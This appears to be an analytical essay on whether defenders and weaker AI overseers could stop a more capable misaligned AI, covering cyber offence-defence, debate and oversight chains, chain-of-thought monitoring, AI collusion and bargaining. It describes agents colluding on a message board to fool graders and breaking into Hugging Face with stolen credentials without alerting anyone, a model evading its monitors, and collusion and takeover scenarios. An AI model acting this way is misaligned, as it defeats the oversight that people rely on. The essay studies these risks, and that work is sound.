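The model also assumes that the defender would find every flaw if it searched hard enough. That is doubtful if the attacker is far more capable, because the defender may not recognise some kinds of flaw. Computer programs once leaked secret keys because their designers hadn't realised that an observer could work out a key from how long a calculation took.

Suppose the defender finds and repairs 95 of the 100 flaws but cannot detect the other 5. If the attacker has an even chance of finding each of those 5, its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.5^5, or 97 percent. More searching by the defender would not lower this chance, so greater investment by both sides would keep helping the attacker.

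The same reasoning favours the defender when it is more capable than the attacker. The attacker may then find only flaws that the defender has already repaired, in which case its chance of getting in falls to zero. The independent model therefore overestimates a defender's chances against a far more capable attacker, and may underestimate them against a less capable one.

A weaker defender can still remove a flaw without finding it. If it deletes a program it doesn't need, or disconnects a machine from the network, the attacker can no longer use any flaw it would have reached that way. The defender can also rely on a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. A simple program can check such a proof even if only a very capable AI could have found it. But the proof covers only what is in the specification, and it doesn't stop an attacker from persuading an employee to hand over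 a password. It is also unclear whether the method can cover software as large as an operating system.

In a comment on otto.barten and Martin's post, Herd calls defences like these a stopgap. He thinks they would work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that can invent and plan far better than people, so they might gain us months or years. He seems right about defences that depend on recognising an attack. It is less clear that he is right about a machine with no connection to the outside world, although an attacker could still target the people who work with it.

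### The evidence from cyber security in 2026

AI systems can now hack well enough that some of this is no longer just theory. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes measures of how well they complete cyber tasks without help. In its May 2026 report, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI found that recent models are improving faster than the earlier trend. The danger is not confined to tests. OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

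Developers have responded by giving defenders earlier or wider access to their strongest models than the public gets. In September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. OpenAI limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The company plans to widen access, with looser restrictions, through a programme called Daybreak.

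These policies are meant to raise *d* in the table before *a* catches up. A head start is valuable if the defenders have the best model available, since they can find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. It also has to be long enough for people to install the repairs, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was.

This evidence is about a world in which the developer controls the strongest model and decides who may use it, so it is much less informative about an attacker that is itself the strongest model. If a company's unreleased system escaped, outside defenders would have only the previous generation of models, and the escaped system might find flaws they had missed.

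A second difficulty is that defenders might unknowingly use a misaligned model to look for flaws. If the model found 100 flaws and reported 95, they would be in the same position as the defender with 5 invisible flaws, except that the attacker would already know all 5. There is no evidence that any current model does this. But in September 2026 AISI reported on simulated tests of a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29 percent of runs, it completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment by tampering with software that others relied on, compared with 6 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These results suggest that defenders would need to supervise Astra closely, though they don't show that it has hostile goals.

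### Does the balance ever change?

Some people, such as Maxwell Tabarrok in his 2023 post *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, expect AI to leave the balance between offence and defence roughly where it is. This is somewhat plausible because most new technologies reach both sides. AI that finds software flaws also helps the people who repair them, and a better understanding of disease helps vaccine makers as well as makers of weapons. Predictions that a new technology will make defence hopeless therefore deserve some suspicion.

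However, the balance between attack and defense has sometimes shifted a lot. Machine guns and barbed wire made it much harder to conquer territory in the First World War, and Garfinkel and Dafoe note that many people think the European powers failed to expect such a long and destructive war because they missed this shift. They also present a model in which the balance can change without any new kind of weapon, just because both sides invest more.

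A record of few attacks can also be misleading. If Bengio is right, people have seldom used biological weapons in war more because attackers feared infection than because anyone's defences were strong. Past wars were also fought by people on both sides, usually with similar access to new ideas, so they are weak evidence about an attacker that is far more capable than every defender and shares nothing with them.

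An essay from The Course Correct argues that there is no single balance between attack and defence, fixed or changing. How hard or risky an attack is depends on who is attacking whom and what they want, and a defence against one threat can make another worse. For example, suppose a country builds impenetrable walls along its borders. A neighbour with biological weapons may have held back for fear that a disease would spread to its own people, and the walls reduce that danger, so the neighbour has less reason to hold back. The essay supports careful work on defence but warns against assuming that a technology is safe to develop faster because people call it defensive.

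The essay also points out that each side can attack as well as defend, so there are two balances between attack and defense. Suppose country A needs three times as many resources to attack B as B needs to defend, but B needs only a sixth as many to attack A as A needs to defend. The essay multiplies the two ratios, 3:1 and 1:6, to get 1:2. Because the result is below one, both countries have an incentive to attack, even though A's attack takes more resources than B's defense.

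The essay mentions a misaligned AI as a case where defenders might be pushed to strike first, because sabotaging its data centres might be easier than protecting every network and laboratory against it. But that would be a serious mistake if the AI turned out to be harmless, so the defenders would need good evidence of misalignment before the AI had done anything obviously hostile.

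## Can weaker AI systems tell that a stronger one is misaligned?

Weaker AI systems would have to recognise that a stronger one was misaligned before they could cut off its computing power or call for its shutdown. Premise 3 is partly the claim that they couldn't recognise this in time.

Recognizing a misaligned system involves three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. A weaker AI overseer might notice a harmful act, such as a break-in. It might also judge a system's goals before the system has done any harm. And it would have to convince whoever must decide what to do, which may be the system's owners or a government.

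Misalignment is usually easiest to detect once a system has acted on it, because actions leave traces. A bank clerk can see that money is missing without knowing how to rob a bank. But the evidence comes too late if the first visible act is the attack itself. A far more capable system might also do harm that looks like ordinary work to everyone else.

Judging goals is harder because a system that behaves well looks much like one that only appears to. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, another Cold Takes post, Karnofsky gives the example of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean when he was in fact hiding his drug use very well. Karnofsky adds that good behaviour under supervision doesn't show how a system would behave once it had power over its supervisors. UK AISI described a similar limit after testing three Anthropic models from 2025 on realistic research tasks. It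 found no sabotage, but warned that its tests might miss a sophisticated model that sabotaged research only when it was confident of success.

### When judging is easier than doing

A weaker system can sometimes judge work it couldn't have done. A hard sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve but a minute to check. Researchers in scalable oversight (ways for people or weaker AI systems to supervise more capable ones) try to make other kinds of work easier to check than to do.

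In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Suppose one debater claims to know the result of a calculation with a million steps, and the judge has time to check only one. The judge asks that debater for the value at the halfway point. If the opponent accepts the value, the disputed error must be in the second half. If not, it must be in the first. After about 20 halvings, one step remains, and the judge can catch a false claim by checking it.

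*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the general result that a judge with limited time can settle any question in a class called PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time.

This works only if the opponent can tell which half contains the error and the question breaks down into steps that the judge can check. "Does this system want to take over?" doesn't break down so neatly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can measure the alignment of a very advanced AI directly, because it isn't safe to give the AI a chance to cause serious harm and see what it does. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and somebody has to judge how much that evidence shows. A debate can divide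 this judgement into smaller ones, but some of those will still be hard.

Debate doesn't always help, even when answers are easy to verify. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model answer coding and logic problems and then defend its answers to a weaker judge. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models, mainly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong answers, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the first condition seems necessary, since a critic that knows no more than the judge can add little.

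An equally capable critic is hard to find when a misaligned system is far ahead of the others. The only one might be a copy of the system itself, which might take its side. A weaker critic from another company could still help the judge by pointing out the flaws it can see.

### What happens as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the overseen system becomes more capable. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer, called the Guard, and an opponent trying to defeat oversight, called Houdini. Each model received two ratings per game, one for each role, on the Elo scale that Kokotajlo used to compare countries. If the Guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

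1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal ratings the chance is 50 percent.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play, then rise linearly with general ability, and level off once the model could not play any better.

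| Game | Overseer's task | Side that gains more from general ability | Predicted success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer among the players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the debater with the true answer | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Overseer | 9.4% |

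Debate's score of 51.7 percent is almost no better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, though it is by far the highest in the table. More encouragingly, on three of the four sets of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. But each debater faced an opponent that was also trying to win, and Engels and colleagues note that advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

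The percentages are also extrapolations. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, and all the models date from early 2025 or before. They were also told to play villains, which may be quite different from having a hidden goal. The study is therefore better evidence that success depends on the task, and usually falls as the gap widens, than it is for any particular success rate.

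### Chains of slightly weaker overseers

The predictions in the table already assume that the overseers work in a chain, with the best number of steps for each game. A trusted system checks one that is slightly more capable, and if that system passes, it checks the next. Each overseer is then closer in capability to the system it checks, but every check has to succeed.

Engels and colleagues work out a simple case in which ratings for both roles rise equally fast with general ability. Let D be the total gap in general ability, *n* the number of steps, and *b* the overseer's built-in advantage, meaning how much higher its rating is than its opponent's when the two are equally capable. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

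1/(1 + 10^((D/*n* − *b*)/400))^*n*.

The table shows the results for a total gap of 800 points.

| Built-in advantage | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 400 | 9% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
| 800 | 50% | 83% | 88% | 87% |

If the task favours the overseer by 400 points, oversight works much better in four small steps than in one large jump, because each overseer is then ahead of the system it checks. Eight steps are worse than four because there are more chances to fail. If the task gives the overseer no advantage, adding steps only makes oversight less likely to succeed. Choosing tasks that favour the overseer therefore matters more than adding steps.

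When each AI system in a chain checks the next, even reliable checks add up to a considerable risk. If each of ten checks succeeds 95 percent of the time, all ten succeed only about 60 percent of the time. Raising that to 95 percent would require each check to succeed about 99.5 percent of the time. A failure also affects later checks, because a misaligned system that passes becomes the trusted overseer of the next one.

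Bowkis and colleagues argue that a similar chain, in which each generation of AI agents helps people assess whether the next is safe, could fail even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the work. Training agents to produce research that people approve of tends to leave in the mistakes that people don't notice. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here a mistake could lead people to release a dangerous system.

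Several pieces of evidence may also be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each of ten studies has a 30 percent chance of missing a misaligned system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. But if they all rely on one assumption that has a 30 percent chance of being false, and miss the system whenever it is false, the chance is still 30 percent. Agents that share training data and internal settings are likely to share assumptions.

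A chain also needs trusted systems at the levels in between, and enough time to test each one. The company that built the leading system might have these intermediate systems, but its rivals might not. If the leading system passed through several levels in a few weeks, even its developer might have to skip some levels. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

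### Reading a stronger model's reasoning

Overseers can sometimes examine a system's reasoning as well as its behaviour. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a weaker AI system can read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called this check valuable but "fragile".

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the check had become weaker. Astra's written reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI told it to.

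OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged it for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often. This could be because Astra misbehaved less, because the monitors caught a smaller share of its misbehaviour, or both. If the share they caught had halved, the flags would have halved with no change in behaviour. OpenAI's other tests also point to better alignment, so weaker detection probably isn't the whole explanation, but it becomes harder to rule out as the model's reasoning reveals less.

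The finding doesn't show that Astra hides anything when nobody tells it to. It also doesn't show that every more capable model will be harder to read, because that depends partly on design. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts fear other companies will adopt Astra's architecture and take it further, until a model's reasoning is completely opaque. Kokotajlo has called for an industry standard to prevent this. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year the method will very probably no longer work for its current purpose.

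This is a reason not to rely on a much stronger system's written reasoning as the main evidence of its goals. Other companies' AI systems would have even less evidence, because they might not have access to that reasoning.

### AI researchers that repair other models

More hopeful evidence comes from an August 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The study had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known problems, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on a model and used the scores to improve the methods.

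The agents made progress on all ten problems. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. The best methods also worked on tests that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the proposals of 28 human researchers, although the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

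In these experiments, however, the AI researcher was far more capable than the small models it was repairing. In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. The two were close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that brought the early version to an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

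That is evidence that a system can improve a slightly stronger one, so one step in a chain of increasingly capable systems might work. It is much weaker evidence about a large gap or a hidden goal. People had already identified the ten problems and could measure them, but a misaligned system might have a problem that nobody had thought to test for. A system that understood the tests might also learn to pass them without changing its goals.

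A monitor, also Opus 4.8, checked the study's own AI researchers for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model's misbehaviour still tends to show in its written reasoning. It warns that this may not be true of future models, and Astra provides some evidence for that.

### Convincing the people who decide

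An overseer that correctly identifies a misaligned system still has to persuade people to act, and false alarms make this harder. Suppose one system in 100 is dangerously misaligned, and the overseer accuses 90 percent of the misaligned systems but also 5 percent of the safe ones. Among 10,000 systems, it would accuse 90 misaligned ones and 495 safe ones, so only about 15 percent of its accusations would be correct. An owner who would lose a lot of money by shutting a system down might reasonably want more evidence.

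The accused system could also dispute the accusation. Karnofsky compares people who rely on one AI to check another to an eight-year-old who has asked one adult to find out whether another is deceiving the child. The adults may soon be arguing about things the child can't follow, and he thinks it is uncertain whether the child could work out the truth.

Experiments with people give some hope. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued about two-answer questions on little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, while hearing a single adviser argue for one answer didn't improve it, so people seem to judge better when they hear both sides. But 58 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and the debaters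 were equally capable, whereas an overseer would be much weaker than the system it was overseeing.

Combining judgements by weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 46 to 65 percent, but the same methods brought no significant gain for AI judges, even in larger groups. When panels of similar judges discussed a case, minorities that started out right abandoned their answer more often than minorities that started out wrong corrected theirs. The opposite happened when the judges were diverse. If the same holds for overseers, similar ones might talk one another out of a correct suspicion that a system is misaligned, so it would be safer to use overseers from different developers and to let people see their individual verdicts.

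How much proof people need also depends on what the overseer asks them to do. A 15 percent chance that a system is dangerous may not justify deleting it, but could easily justify pausing it for a week to run more tests. A pause becomes more disruptive once hospitals, banks or armies depend on the system every day.

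## Would the other AI systems resist, or make a deal?

An AI overseer that correctly identifies a misaligned system may still have reasons not to report it. The misaligned system might offer it something, or both might do better if people lost control. Premise 4 is that some of the other AI systems would stand aside or collude, that is, cooperate with the misaligned system against the interests of the people who run them.

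A system that changes sides does more damage than one that stands aside. In the earlier example, a leader's share of the effective effort rose from 57 to 67 percent when a third of the others' computing power stood idle. If that third joined the leader instead, the share would be about 71 percent. Some writers expect nearly all the AI systems to change sides together, which would be much worse.

### The case for collusion

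In point 34 of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky argues that if twenty superintelligences with different goals shared a world with people, the superintelligences would naturally cooperate with one another and leave people out. He says people couldn't take part in their agreements because nobody could reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

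In point 35, Yudkowsky imagines using one AI to check another. An AI that secretly wants to make staples designs some molecular machinery, and an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips has to approve the design. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design, and a checker able to verify that commitment would have a good reason to approve. He also gives a version that needs no unusual decision theory. The designer hides in its design the program for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two AIs, and only a superhuman checker would notice the program.

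Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, made a more general argument in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost, for example by merging* (2019). He expects AI systems to coordinate much more easily than people can. Two of them could build a successor that pursues a combination of their goals, and hand it everything they own. Neither would then have anything left with which to break the agreement. Either system could show the other a false copy of its own code, but this matters less if they build the successor together, because each can inspect the successor's code as it is written.

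*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes another route, in which the AI systems never communicate. Good reasoners tend to arrive at the same methods, so a superintelligence could predict what the others will do by looking at its own reasoning. The essay compares them to two criminals who know each other so well that they give the police the same alibi without having agreed on one. People would be like a third criminal, a stranger to the other two, who tells a different story and gets caught.

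That comparison assumes the parties face the same choice. A system with most of the world's computers is in a different position from one with very few, so even if the two reason identically, the first can't infer that the second will act the same way.

Merging and code inspection work only if the systems can state their own goals and read each other's. The essay assumes that superintelligences would have worked out how to do this. But the first AI capable of a takeover might be a neural network that can't read its own goals from its internal numbers. It would then have as much trouble verifying a partner as people have verifying it. These arguments are therefore strongest for systems far beyond human ability, and weaker for the period when the other systems still have a reasonable chance of stopping the leader.

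### Rivals who divided other people's land

The "common-sense" argument in the essay's title relies only on ordinary negotiation. In its example, you belong to a pre-industrial tribe, and two industrial nations that hate each other arrive to colonise your land. You know where the resources are, so you offer to guide one nation and help it cheat the other. Its representatives take your offer seriously, but before they next meet you, they meet their rivals many times and hint at your offer to win small concessions. The rivals work out what you are planning and make a better offer than you could, and the two nations divide your land between them.

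The tribe in this story loses because the two nations can talk to each other faster and more often than it can talk to either of them. This gives the nations more chances to protect their interests, even though neither is loyal to the other. Similarly, AI systems might exchange thousands of proposals in the time a person takes to read one. They might also hide messages in ordinary text where only another AI would notice them.

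History has many examples. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory without any African state taking part. In 1900, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and Japan were among eight powers that sent troops to China to put down the Boxer uprising. Russia and Japan went to war with each other four years later, and by the end of 1914 Germany was at war with the other four.

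Some weaker countries did better. Ethiopia bought weapons from rival European powers and used them to defeat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer state to a border with the other, though it gave up a lot of territory to both. So a weaker party could benefit from a rivalry if it could fight, or if its survival was useful to both rivals. People might be useful to AI systems in this way while the systems need them to run factories and power stations. But colonial powers also usually wanted living workers and customers, which a misaligned AI with enough robots would not need.

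A commenter on the essay argues that AI systems that are at least partly aligned should find it easier to form a coalition than misaligned systems with random goals, which have nothing in common, because the partly aligned ones share some concern for people. The commenter compares this to the Allies combining against the Axis in the Second World War.

But the Soviet Union was one of the Allies, so a shared enemy seems to have mattered more than shared values. AI systems that don't care about people might still join them against a system that threatened everyone, which is one reason for optimism. But a shared enemy doesn't make those systems reliable allies afterwards. Britain went to war over Poland, yet in 1945 it settled Poland's eastern border with the United States and the Soviet Union, without the Polish government in exile.

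### Why AI systems might not collude

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks other writers assume too readily that advanced AI systems would collude. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a limited task, instead of a few agents with long-term plans. A system that checks a proof and then stops would have no obvious reason to accept a deal, even for half the universe. Developers could also make collusion harder by using systems with different training, knowledge and roles, and by limiting what the systems can remember and say to one another.

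Developers have to make these choices and keep making them. Companies now sell agents that work for days, remember what they have done and pass tasks to other agents, because customers find such agents useful. Drexler's argument is therefore better as advice on how to build AI systems than as a prediction of how they will behave.

A conspiracy also becomes harder to keep secret as it grows. If twenty AI systems are conspiring and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting the others, the chance that nobody does is about 36 percent. If all twenty are copies that make the same decision, that chance is 95 percent.

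People could also reward the first system that reports a conspiracy. Suppose twenty conspirators would split the world's resources equally if their plan worked, and each thinks the plan has a 40 percent chance of working. Each then expects 2 percent of those resources on average, so a system that values resources in proportion to their size would do better to report the plan for any reward above 2 percent. That reward would be enormous, but people would have to give it only once, while the leader has to keep all twenty conspirators satisfied. With only two conspirators, the reward would have to exceed 20 percent.

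People would normally offer much smaller rewards. The "common-sense" essay compares them to offering a paperclip maker two extra paperclips while it is negotiating over a galaxy. People could promise a share of the future too, but the system would have to believe them. They would also need to reward only reports they could confirm, since otherwise a misaligned system could collect the reward by accusing an honest rival.

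Testers could also deter conspiracies by sending out fake invitations to conspire. If nine in ten invitations were fake, a system that couldn't tell which were real should accept only if its gain from a real conspiracy was more than nine times its loss from getting caught. This works against systems that are not much better than the testers at spotting a fake. A far more capable system might recognise the tests and ignore them, and people would struggle to fake commitments that it could verify.

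### Why rivals usually bargain, and why bargains fail

Whether AI systems would fight or make a deal depends partly on what leads to war in general. Fearon's theory, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein used to defend their model, starts from the fact that war is destructive. Two sides that agree on who would probably win should therefore both prefer a bargain.

Goldstein illustrates this with a prize worth 1. If A has a 50 percent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20 percent of the prize, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to A, and the same to B. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to fighting. If A's chance of winning is only 30 percent, fighting is worth 0.24 to A and 0.56 to B, so the weaker party can still get a bargain that both prefer to fighting, but its share is smaller, between 0.24 and 0.44.

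Bargains fail when the two sides disagree too much about their chances of winning. If each thinks its chance is 70 percent, each expects 0.56 from fighting, and no division can give both that much. AI systems may be better than people at estimating each other's strength, which would make deals among them easier. But each would have a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms.

Commitment is a harder problem. A credible commitment is a promise that the other side can rely on because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the promiser worse off. Goldstein argues that such promises are especially hard to make when one side is quickly becoming more powerful. Suppose people have a 70 percent chance of winning a war against an AI this year but only a 20 percent chance next year. If war still destroys a fifth of the prize, fighting now is worth 0.56 to people and 0.24 to the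 AI. Both would do better with a permanent division that gave people 0.65 and the AI 0.35. But by next year, fighting would be worth 0.64 to the AI, so it would have a reason to demand at least that much, leaving people with no more than 0.36. If the AI can't bind itself to the original terms, people do better to attack now.

Some bargains themselves change the balance of power. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights, whose high ground would give a military advantage to whichever side held it. He expects the same difficulty if people and AI systems negotiate over an off switch, since an AI that accepts the switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation.

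A conspiracy with a much stronger AI is a bargain of this kind. The stronger AI needs its weaker partner before the takeover but may not need it afterwards. The partner should doubt any promise of a share unless it can keep control of something the stronger AI needs, or the two can merge as Wei Dai suggests.

Goldstein also notes that his kind of model stops being interesting when one side is far stronger, because that side then loses almost nothing by fighting. The same would apply between AI systems, so a leader that could disable the others with almost no loss would have little reason to make a deal for their help.

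AI systems might still reach agreements with one another more easily than with people. If several people try to name the same positive number without speaking, they tend to choose 1, because it stands out. Such focal points also help enemies limit a war, for example by stopping at a coastline or sparing cities. Goldstein worries that people and AI systems would share too few focal points, since an AI may have no cities or civilians. But two AI systems would be alike in these respects, and if they had learned from similar data, the same solutions would probably stand out to both.

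### A contest among three

A bargain between two parties can make both better off, but when there is a third party, two of them can bargain at its expense. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a strong AI (S), a weaker AI (W) and humans (H) are dividing resources worth 1 in total. Each party or pair can secure the following amount whatever the others do.

| Party or pair | Amount it can hold |
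|---|---|
| S alone | 0.80 |
| W alone | 0.05 |
| H alone | 0.02 |
| S and W together | 0.98 |
| S and H together | 0.95 |
| W and H together | 0.20 |

S begins with 0.80, and W and H begin with 0.10 each. S and W together have 0.90 but could hold 0.98, so both can gain by combining against H. H can then win W back with a better offer, because W and H together can always hold 0.20.

| Step | S | W | H |
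|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| S makes W an offer | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| H outbids S | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| S outbids H | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| H outbids S | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| S outbids H | 0.805 | 0.175 | 0.02 |
| H outbids S | 0.80 | 0.179 | 0.021 |
| S and H turn on W | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

By the seventh row, H has given up nearly everything above the 0.02 it could have held alone. But W now has so much that S and H both gain by allying against it. After the last step, W and H have only 0.13 between them but could hold 0.20 together. W could offer H 0.12 and keep 0.08, which would start the bargaining again.

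No other division would be stable. To keep any pair from gaining by breaking away, S and W must have at least 0.98 between them, S and H at least 0.95, and W and H at least 0.20. These amounts add up to 2.13 and count each party twice, so the three would need at least 1.065 in total, but there is only 1 to divide.

The result therefore depends on who can make a credible commitment first. If S and W can commit to a deal at the second row, people (H) are left with 0.02. If W and H can commit to each other at the start, S has nobody to recruit, and W and H keep 0.10 each. S and H could also commit to a deal and divide 0.95. That would be bad for W, but people would be better off than at the start if they got more than 0.10.

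W's choice depends on how much it trusts each side. Suppose S offers it 0.14 and people offer it 0.10, and W expects to end up with 0.05 if its chosen partner breaks the agreement. Let *q* be the chance that S keeps its word and *r* the chance that people do. Siding with S is worth 0.05 + 0.09*q* to W, and siding with people is worth 0.05 + 0.05*r*, so W should side with S if *q* is more than about 0.56 times *r*. S needs to be at least 56 percent reliable if W trusts people completely, but only 28 percent reliable if W thinks people are 50 percent reliable.

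One reason for W to distrust people is that they could delete it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* gives the example of an agent that earns the same reward in every period, values each period 1 percent less than the one before, and has a 1 percent chance of permanent shutdown in each period under human control. Its future is worth about 50 periods' reward, compared with 100 if there were no risk of shutdown. A believable promise never to delete such an agent would therefore nearly double the value of staying under human control. Laws that let AI systems hold property or enforce contracts might make such promises easier to believe.

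The example also assumes that fighting destroys nothing. If an attack on people destroyed 0.08 and an attack on W destroyed 0.05, S and either partner could together hold only 0.90, the same as they have at the start. No pair would then gain by breaking away, so the starting division would be stable. A defence can help people even if it can't win, as long as attacking them would destroy so much that the attackers wouldn't gain. But S would still hold most of the world, as it does at the start.

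People also have to realise that they are in a negotiation. Goldstein expects many to assume that AI systems will always obey, and so never consider making one an offer. In the example, if people made W no offer, S could recruit it by offering slightly more than 0.10.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, gives some evidence of how AI agents treat one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control.

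OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents separate hacking exercises and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the exercises were accidentally impossible, and the agents given those looked for ways to cheat. Some of them found a place where they could leave messages for others, and about 1,200 agents eventually used it. They worked together on ways to fool the program they thought would grade them, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the grading worked.

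Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the message board, and a few later became coordinators who assigned work to the rest. Most shared their discoveries freely instead of trading them. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercise but give the others useful information. One agent that had promised to do this tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its promise, and it apparently decided to go ahead.

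They also had some of the problems one would expect from Fearon's theory. Agents sometimes ignored one another's requests to wait, or overwrote one another's work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent an instruction. At least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

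Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the plan.

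None of the agents alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents decided that reporting wasn't part of their task. Others saw no easy way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents had the authority to decide.

The attack weakened sharply early on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as its main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but think something outside the agents' control probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was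 responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were behind it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

Other AI systems did help to stop the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analysed the intrusion "largely with AI of our own". According to SecurityBrief UK, language models helped sort the company's security alerts, and analysis agents then worked through a log of more than 17,000 events to establish what the intruders had touched. Hugging Face had assigned these systems to find intruders, so they are a modest example of the defence LeCun hopes for. But the attackers were trying to cheat on a test, and an AI attempting a takeover might try much harder to stay hidden.

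For premise 4, the main limitation is that all the attacking agents came from one developer. About 95 percent were copies of a single model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had similar tasks, and one agent's success did not hurt the others. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether AI systems with different goals would collude. It is much stronger evidence against treating copies of one model as independent checks on one another.

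The investigators also faced a version of this problem. They had too many transcripts to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine work. The investigators saw no sign that it was lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

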